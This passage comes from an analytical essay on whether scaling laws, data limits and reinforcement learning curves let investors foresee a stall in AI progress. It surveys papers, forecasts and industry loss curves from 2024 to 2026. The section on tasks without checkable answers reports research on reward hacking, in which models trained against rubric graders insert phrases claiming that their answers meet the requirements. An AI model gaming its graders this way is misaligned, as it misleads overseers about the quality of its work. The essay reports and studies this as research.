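The model in this example keeps improving at the same rate, but near the top of the scale each gain in score is only about a quarter of the previous one. Shukla reports that his gains shrink by a factor of about 3.6 per step. Any curve of this shape would produce similarly shrinking gains near its ceiling, so the pattern follows from his choice of curve.

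Shukla tried other families of curves and got similar results at high compute, but those curves level off too. Two models are also too few to show that an S-shape is right. He also took the exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues and applied it to compute, but in their equation 0.34 describes the returns to parameters, and the exponent for compute is about 0.15.

The capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has no such ceiling because it combines 38 benchmarks of different difficulty. The best models' scores on it rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method uses neither dates nor compute, so the straight line is not built into it. Over the same period, scores on individual tests flattened within a few years or even months. This does not contradict Ord, because developers were multiplying their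 compute every year to stay on that line.

### How better methods offset the cost

Developers can also move down the loss curve by getting more out of each chip and operation. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Chien-Ping Lu argues that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. Lu defines efficiency as the amount of useful model computation a developer gets from a given amount of power and time. It rises with better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, and better software.

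In an earlier paper, *The Race to Efficiency* (2025), Lu put time into the scaling law:

$$L = L_0\,M^{-\kappa}, \qquad M = 1+\frac{2^{gt}-1}{g\ln 2}$$

$L_0$ is the loss after a first year of computing, and $L$ is the loss $t$ years later. $M$ is all the compute so far, counted in multiples of the first year's, and $\kappa$ is the scaling exponent. Efficiency doubles $g$ times a year, while power use stays constant. One of Lu's examples is a 32 per cent cut in loss with an exponent of 0.048, the same as in Branwen's formula. This takes about 3,000 times the first year's compute. The equation gives these waiting times:

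| Efficiency doublings per year | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |

The exponent is the same in every row, so the difference between four years and three millennia depends entirely on how quickly engineers and researchers find improvements. Lu compares this pace with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He regards it as an expectation around which an industry organised its investment, not as a law of nature. AI has no agreed pace of this kind yet. We can therefore use his argument to work out what scaling needs, but not to predict whether researchers will supply it.

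*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software, including better data, cuts the training compute needed to reach a given ability about sixfold a year. That is equivalent to doubling compute about 2.6 times a year, before counting any improvement in chips. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter lists other estimates, ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

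The highest estimates partly measure how much easier it gets to catch up with existing models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the minimum cost of matching an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. One reader of the LessWrong version objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could match these models cheaply. But investors in a leading company care more about the cost of surpassing the best existing model, which may fall much more slowly.

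### Progress without much more compute

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. That limit is less than three times what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year from the Llama 3 level, it would have risen 25-fold in two years.

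Kaplan explains that ability has grown over the past few years mainly because of algorithmic progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay, adds that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single training run exceeding $10^{26}$ operations. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

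The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind commercial models, points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

Even with those exceptions, Kaplan's statement is a problem for the argument against a winter. A scaling law predicts the loss of a model trained with known methods on a known kind of data. If most of the recent progress came from changes in methods and data, the law did not predict that progress. An investor who extended a curve fitted in 2024 would have expected too little from a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 2026. The investor also could not tell from that curve whether researchers were about to run out of improvements. If they did, the curve for the old methods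 would continue as before, and each new model would cost far more than the last.

### Whether discoveries will keep coming

One reason to expect more discoveries is that researchers can test a great many ideas when they have enough compute. The same fact makes discovery vulnerable to a loss of funding. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a simple model in which

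$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

In this model, if a company halved its research compute but kept all its researchers, progress would slow by 27 per cent. Halving both would slow it by half.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes discovery depend on compute even more strongly. In its model, investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. Compute and METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and the paper derives from this model that the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. A slowdown in compute would then slow both algorithmic progress and growth in the time horizon. The model assumes that AI systems can't improve their own software fast enough to need no further compute,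 so its forecasts may be too pessimistic if AI takes over much of the research.

Some improvements also save more compute in larger runs. The Epoch AI essay describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Some of the progress that seems to come from new discoveries may therefore be the growing benefit of a few old ones. That benefit would stop growing if training runs stopped getting bigger. The experiment was tiny by commercial standards, though, and the essay does not treat it as conclusive.

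Another worry is that researchers' work has become too similar. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly attention is spread over keywords. It is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if one gets it all. The coefficient had stayed flat through earlier booms and slumps, then rose from 0.26 in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, to 0.33 in 2025. More than half of the recorded moves between subfields were into AI.

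They also counted ideas, treating each noun that appeared in at least 10 papers in two consecutive years as one idea. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas grew towards a higher ceiling and then fell below it. The fall was steeper after the transformer than after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom in 2012. Their explanation is that new breakthroughs combine ideas from different places, so a field has less to combine when everyone works on the same thing.

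This is a plausible reason for doubt, but it is weak evidence of a coming stall. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that nouns are an imperfect measure of ideas, because researchers can develop new methods while using old words. The data also cannot show that the transformer caused the narrowing. Much industrial research goes unpublished, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do a lot of the relevant work. Lu, Bao and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion about language models. So far the narrowing has not stopped models from improving.

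### How much text is left

Scaling also requires more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow with the square root of compute, so a developer with 100 times the compute needs 10 times the text. The table uses the Chinchilla equation and its published constants to predict what happens if there is no more text and the developer can only make the model larger. It starts from Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

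| Compute | Loss if data grows too | Loss if data stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 1.86 | 1.89 |
| 100 times | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 times | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.85 |

With fixed data, the first tenfold increase in compute still gives more than half of the usual gain, and the third gives about a quarter. A shortage of text would therefore slow progress gradually, and developers could calculate the slowdown in advance if nothing else changed.

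*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates when the shortage would begin. The 2024 revision puts the usable stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that, if trends continue, developers will train on datasets about as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models, which means training a small model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends so that it is cheaper to run.

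How soon developers run out of text depends heavily on overtraining. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{26}$ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, a small fraction of the stock. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter. At 100 times Chinchilla's ratio, the same run would need about 180 trillion tokens. Kaplan's figures suggest a later date, because a company that makes progress without much larger runs also needs less new text.

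Developers can also add to the stock of text. In comments on Econlib, Branwen said people often claimed between 2020 and 2022 that developers had already used all the text there was, which he thought was obviously wrong. Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that some people mistook for the whole internet, contained nothing from Twitter, and developers could also license newspaper archives or pay graduate students $20 an hour to write. But paid writing can't replace the web. At a thousand words an hour, a billion dollars would buy about 50 billion words, less than 5 per cent of Chinchilla's training data.

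### Repeating and inventing text

A developer who has run out of new text can train on the old text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and that further passes were worth less and less. Their equation for the value of repeated data is

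$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes about 10.5 times, and an unlimited number only 16 times. Since the need for data grows with the square root of compute, 3.7 times the data supports about 14 times the compute. At fivefold growth a year, that lasts about a year and a half. It doesn't postpone the dates that Villalobos and colleagues gave, because their estimate of the stock already allows for some repetition.

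Developers with plenty of compute can do better than repeating the text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues fixed the training data at 200 million tokens and increased the compute. They penalised large parameter values much more strongly than usual, which reduces memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with enough compute, this would match an ordinary recipe given about five times as much data. One smaller model trained to imitate the group kept most of the benefit. This is encouraging, but 200 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what Chinchilla used, and the gain may not be the same at commercial scale.

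The other option is synthetic data, text that a model writes for training other models. Feiyang Kang and colleagues compared several mixtures in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Models trained only on web pages rephrased by another model learned no faster than models trained on the original pages. But models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Training only on textbooks written by a model gave a notably higher loss on many kinds of text. In these experiments, synthetic text worked best when mixed with human writing, so it could extend the supply of human text without replacing it.

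Synthetic data can be very efficient when a better model writes it or supplies the answers. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. This helps companies that are behind, since they have a better model to imitate. The company with the best model has to get new information elsewhere, for instance by having models solve problems whose answers a program can check.

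### Data as the source of progress

Patel and Han give a reason to take the data limit seriously even though better methods have helped so much. They tried to measure how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better models and how much from better data. For each year, they took a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2. They trained models with recipes and data from different years, such as a 2025 recipe with 2019 data, using up to $10^{19}$ operations. Because loss isn't comparable across datasets, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

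Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent. The 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers trained programs to pick out the text that helps models most.

Together the two gains come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, much less than the sixfold estimate. The comparison isn't fair, because Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and used very small models. They warn that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from messy text. They also think better model designs helped mainly by making large training runs possible, which small experiments can't measure.

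If their result holds at larger scales, diminishing returns and scarce data are more closely connected than they seem. Developers have offset the rising cost of scaling largely by finding and selecting better text, but a fixed supply limits how much they can select. Strict selection also leaves less text, which developers then have to repeat dozens of times. Patel and Han say this gives worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality. They write that the main driver of pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data added little. They have no particular reason to expect that synthetic data adds little, but they didn't test whether it does.

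A data limit is therefore only partly foreseeable. The warning came from people who counted the available text and compared it with demand, not from the small training runs in premise 2. They published it years in advance, whereas no one gave such early warning about expert systems. However, their forecast covers a six-year range, over which fivefold annual growth would multiply compute more than 15,000 times. An investor could have known since 2022 that public text would probably run short, but not whether models would stop improving when it did.

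## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have predictable returns?

Since late 2024, AI companies have made much of their progress by using compute in two newer ways. They train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and they let the finished models reason for longer before answering. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. An investor would therefore need new curves to predict the returns from both methods. Researchers have found some, but the curves for reinforcement learning seem to level off, and they can't be used to forecast nearly as far ahead as the curves for pretraining.

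### How the two methods work

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training procedure. The model receives 48 mathematics problems at a time and writes 16 solutions to each. A program checks the final answers, and training compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25. Each right solution is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less so.

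If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is one reason to expect progress on a fixed set of problems to slow as the model masters the easier ones and keeps failing the hardest.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which takes inference compute. Developers can also spend inference compute on several attempts at one problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports results on AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93 per cent when it used a trained scoring function to choose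 among 1,000.

### What the o1 charts left out

The same announcement, in September 2024, made the first public claim that accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of both kinds of compute. Its two charts plotted o1's AIME accuracy against training compute and against the compute used while answering, each on a logarithmic scale, and the points in both lay close to a straight line. Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that such a line means compute must grow exponentially to keep accuracy rising steadily, which is easy to miss because the chart looks like healthy progress.

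OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. Readers could tell that each axis covered roughly a hundredfold range, but not where it started, so nobody outside the company could work out how much compute a further gain would require. The label on the training chart was also ambiguous. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the label must refer only to reinforcement learning compute, since otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining unfinished.

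Both charts also covered only one mathematics exam. When OpenAI had people compare answers to open-ended questions, the reviewers strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues did the first large public study of how reinforcement learning scales. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for an hour. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results more reliably than a power law:

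$$R=R_0+(A-R_0)\,\frac{C^{B}}{C^{B}+C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $C$ is the reinforcement learning compute so far, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. The other three quantities come from fitting the curve:

- $A$ is the ceiling, the success rate that the model approaches with unlimited compute.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
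- $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later results followed it closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results well up to 45,000. When they repeated the training three times, the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02.

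This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but it supports only a weaker version of the claim that a stall would show early in small, cheap runs (premise 2). The forecast for the longest run was based on the first half of that run, after half the money had been spent. It also extended to only twice the compute covered by the data, whereas Marin forecast its Delphi model from pretraining runs with about 1/300 of the compute.

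The ceiling matters even more for the argument. Khatri and colleagues measured $B$ at about 2 for their best recipe in one set of comparisons. The table uses that value, with an invented starting rate of 30 per cent and a ceiling of 60 per cent. The last column extends a straight line through the first three points, as someone might do on a chart like OpenAI's.

| Compute, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Success rate on the S-curve | Straight-line forecast |
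|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 33.0% | 33% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.0% | 57% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 69% |
| 27 | 60.0% | 81% |

The line fits the first three points perfectly but predicts the later ones badly. The Chinchilla equation for pretraining also has a limit, but models approach it slowly, since ten times the compute removes only about 30 per cent of the loss above that limit. Far along the S-curve for reinforcement learning, ten times the compute removes about 99 per cent of the remaining gap. Reinforcement learning with a fixed recipe therefore gives large gains quickly and then almost none.

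A developer who fits the S-curve early enough can predict when gains will level off, and the argument against a winter relies on that kind of foresight. But the predicted ceiling applies only to the training recipe used. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Anyone who had taken 0.52 as the limit of reinforcement learning would have been misled by a numerical flaw. Longer answers, larger batches of problems and a larger model also raised the ceiling. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

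The ceiling may be partly predictable from pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports correlations of −0.93 to −0.99 between a model's pretraining loss and its performance after reinforcement learning, so models with a lower loss nearly always performed better after it. This fits Pachocki's emphasis on pretraining, provided the later training stays the same.

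### Straight lines and S-curves in 2026

Companies still tend to publish results that follow a straight line. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success on training problems rising with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and smooth gains on problems the model had not seen. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it designed its reinforcement learning to sustain the same kind of increase over many thousands of steps. These straight lines may be the middle sections of S-curves.

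It is hard to tell in advance whether a training run's results will keep following a straight line or level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two training runs on a model with 14 billion parameters. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over that range. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The run trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its results.

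Both equations forecast mathematics scores well up to twice the compute, but they were less reliable for programming and planning. Training on one subject was also a poor guide to performance in others. After the same mathematics training, scores for models from two families moved in opposite directions on many other kinds of task. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues found that scores on outside tests stopped improving while the success rate on problems like those in training kept rising. A company's training results could therefore keep improving as predicted after its product had stopped getting better.

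### Ord's estimate of the cost

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much compute reinforcement learning needs. Using 100 times more inference compute raised o1's AIME accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more training compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord judged the training slope to be half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take two 100-fold increases in training compute, or 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's later results for o3, its next reasoning model, were roughly consistent with this estimate, as accuracy rose from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold range.

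Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a step with inference alone takes about 1,000 times more. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, he estimated that it would take about 1,000,000 times more compute to match the same step.

Companies could afford the early increases because they had been spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.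 Elon Musk's company xAI suggested in July 2025 that the two cost the same for Grok 4. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase at other companies, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that his data are thin. He had to read slopes from a few points on charts with unnumbered axes, and the results are uncertain. For example, his rounded percentages for o1 give a factor of about 4,300 rather than 10,000. Epoch AI also notes that performance climbed more than twice as steeply with the best recipe in Khatri and colleagues' study as with a common older one, so OpenAI's early charts may be a poor guide to later training.

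The reply accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer reasoning well, and that customers pay for this reasoning every time. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Meta also found that penalising long reasoning made Muse Spark solve problems with far fewer tokens, and that the model then improved further by reasoning at greater length again.

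Ord's arithmetic is still a good reason not to assume that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 will continue at the same rate. His wider conclusion is now weaker, because he assumed that pretraining had stalled, leaving inference as the main way to turn compute into ability. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

### Returns to longer reasoning

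*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), contains some of the broadest measurements of how inference compute affects scores. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. They allowed between ten and a thousand times more tokens than usual, and let models submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, computer tasks and difficult academic questions, scores kept rising well past the usual token limits.

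AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program it has written.

AISI also found a power law that could help a company estimate costs. For programming and cybersecurity tasks, the number of tokens a model needs grows as the time a skilled person would take raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI lists forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones as an open problem.

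Some of the gains may also be hard to reproduce in ordinary use. In one version of the experiment, the models received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct. A customer who wants a new program or a legal opinion usually can't provide that feedback.

### Tasks without checkable answers

Developers training a model to write medical explanations have no answer key, so they often have another model grade each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to score higher, but the score can rise without the answers getting better.

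In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its untrained version when judges used the rubric, but lost when they compared the answers as a whole. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that the training score and an independent measure of quality diverge. It proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each step to make it harder for the model to exploit particular criteria.

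*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports an example from science questions in which one model first imitated a teacher's answers and then trained on a rubric with reinforcement learning. After this training, 75.2 per cent of its answers contained phrases that claimed or implied that they met the requirements. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of another model, which was prepared differently before reinforcement learning, barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

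A better recipe can therefore avoid this failure. The training curve alone would not reveal the problem, because the first model's original score was nearly as good as the second's. For this kind of work, investors need an independent measure of quality before they can rely much on any forecast.

Not even all checkable tasks have benefited. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures after reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not trained models for such conditions, though the earlier data are too sparse to be sure.

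### When progress moves to a new curve

Supporters of the argument can fairly point out that progress continued, and that companies found other profitable uses for compute as larger pretraining runs became expensive. This fits Sutton's claim that general methods which exploit computation win in the long run, and it makes a lasting stall less likely than we would expect from the pretraining curve alone.

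But investors could not have used the old curve to predict this change, since GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss. The surprise was a pleasant one, but the pretraining curve would not have helped them predict a failure of reinforcement learning either.

The switch therefore gives more reason to trust researchers than to trust forecasts. It weakens premise 4, that investors can work out roughly what the next model will be worth, because much of that worth may come from a method that has no scaling curve yet. Once a method has a curve, a company may be able to predict when that method will stop producing worthwhile gains, but it still has to persuade investors that another method will arrive before then.

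## Did anyone foresee the slowdown of 2024–2025 and the acceleration of 2026?

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2025, then fell quickly in 2026. If scaling curves give early warning of a stall, someone should have predicted both the slowdown and the recovery, but nobody seems to have publicly predicted either by extending a loss curve. The press reported the slowdown about 20 months after it began, and the best forecasts of the recovery came from people who had counted chips.

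### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. News outlets soon declared scaling dead, as Transformer, a publication about AI, recounted the following year. Altman replied on social media, "there is no wall".

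Others in the industry were less sure. The investor Marc Andreessen said that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed the debate because scaling laws are observations that have held so far, "not physical laws". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of deep learning, quotes both men in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025).

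In December, Sutskever said in a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that compute was still growing, but that the field had reached "peak data" because there was only one internet. He expected AI agents, synthetic data and inference compute to come next. OpenAI had already begun scaling inference compute with its first reasoning model, released three months earlier.

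The news reports gave neither losses nor compute, so readers had no way to tell whether the scaling law had failed.

### Marcus's case against pure scaling

Marcus had been arguing for a limit since March 2022, when he published the essay *Deep learning is hitting a wall*. His main objections were that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as deep comprehension, and that they are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably began to do after decades. Altman and Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, mocked him in public.

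In February 2025, Marcus thought events were proving him right. Elon Musk had just released Grok 3, which used 15 times the compute of Grok 2, and had promised the smartest AI on Earth. It still made occasional errors in spelling and basic mathematics, and it confidently told Marcus about an earthquake in Montana that had never happened. Marcus agreed that longer reasoning would help for a while. But companies demonstrated it almost entirely on mathematics and programming, where they could generate large amounts of verified training data, and he doubted it would work as well on open-ended problems.

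He concluded that many AI companies would never earn back their investment. He argued that about half a trillion dollars had been spent on the idea that scaling would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can. The companies all knew roughly the same methods, so they were fighting a price war with unreliable products. "Expect a major correction, possibly soon," he wrote. He still wanted investors to fund AI, but to back new ideas instead of more scaling.

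Marcus's first objection has held up well, since a lower loss has predicted particular abilities poorly. His second is true, but he gave no date or number, so no result could have counted against it. His doubts about reasoning were too strong. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the best accuracy on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary computer software, rose from about 5 per cent in 2024 to 66.3 per cent in 2025, close to the human score of about 72 per cent. The tasks are neither mathematics nor programming, but a program can still check the results, so Marcus could reply that they aren't truly open-ended.

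The correction Marcus expected did not come soon. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 (Lynch 2026, *Inside the AI Index*). Marcus was right that companies would need more than larger pretraining runs, but wrong to expect investors to lose patience once they noticed this.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and had seen this as "a big disaster". OpenAI removed the model from its API that July.

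Loss figures that OpenAI published 21 months after the release suggest that the pretraining itself had worked. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, nearly 4 per cent below GPT-4's 0.91. Each whole step in the GPT series had taken about 100 times more compute, so the half step to GPT-4.5 would have taken about ten times more. The Chinchilla equation also predicts a fall of just under 4 per cent for ten times the compute. The match is partly luck, because the test text was different and OpenAI's methods had changed, but it gives no sign that loss had stopped falling with compute as the scaling law predicts.

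According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, the GPT-4.5 team preferred loss to benchmarks as its main measure. The team saw pretraining as compression and reasoned that a model which predicts unseen text well must have found the structure behind it. The project succeeded by that measure, but customers who wanted help with programming used a different one and chose other models.

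In March 2025, a month after the release, the society that hosted the 1984 panel on AI winters, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could give that answer and still expect ten more years of rapid progress, so the result is not a forecast of a stall, though people often cite it as one. The companies were also about to stop relying on larger pretraining runs alone, so nobody went on to test the strategy that the question was about.

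GPT-5 gave outsiders almost no evidence about the scaling law, though its release in August 2025 seemed to confirm the headlines about a slowdown. If OpenAI had kept to the old pattern of 100-fold increases in compute, GPT-5's pretraining would have taken about $10^{27}$ operations. Epoch AI estimated that it took less compute than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 was therefore evidence about OpenAI's choices, and could not show what more compute would have achieved.

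Transformer explains those choices partly by a shortage of chips. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The H100 chips of 2025 were about three times as good, so a run 100 times larger would have needed some 800,000 for a similar time. According to You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of the year and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Even a run of $10^{27}$ operations would have used about half of them for three months, which he thought "pretty irresponsible".

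The other reason was that reinforcement learning gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was only on hold until reasoning caught up. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that companies were still building the data centres needed for 100 times GPT-4's compute, and asked people to "let the labs cook". Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. You did not expect a run of $10^{27}$ operations until 2027.

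The debate about whether AI had hit a wall took place during one of the fastest periods of progress on record. METR originally estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a later update, reports that for recent models it had been doubling roughly every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up in the same measure, but both sources date the start of the speed-up to 2024.

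### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wrote that the decision had taken some thought because the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands. He published them because he wanted AI companies to agree not to train models with a loss below some threshold until they could understand and monitor such models well enough. The losses are the most detailed public record of a company's pretraining, but investors could not have seen them during the slowdown.

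OpenAI measured every model on the same set of computer code, taken from its own software and kept out of the training data. Code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so the losses are low. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means that it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. The model that began to produce important results in mathematics had a loss of 0.76, which is equivalent to 2.1 tokens.

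Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR two days later. They fitted two straight lines to the published models, leaving out one that OpenAI used only internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

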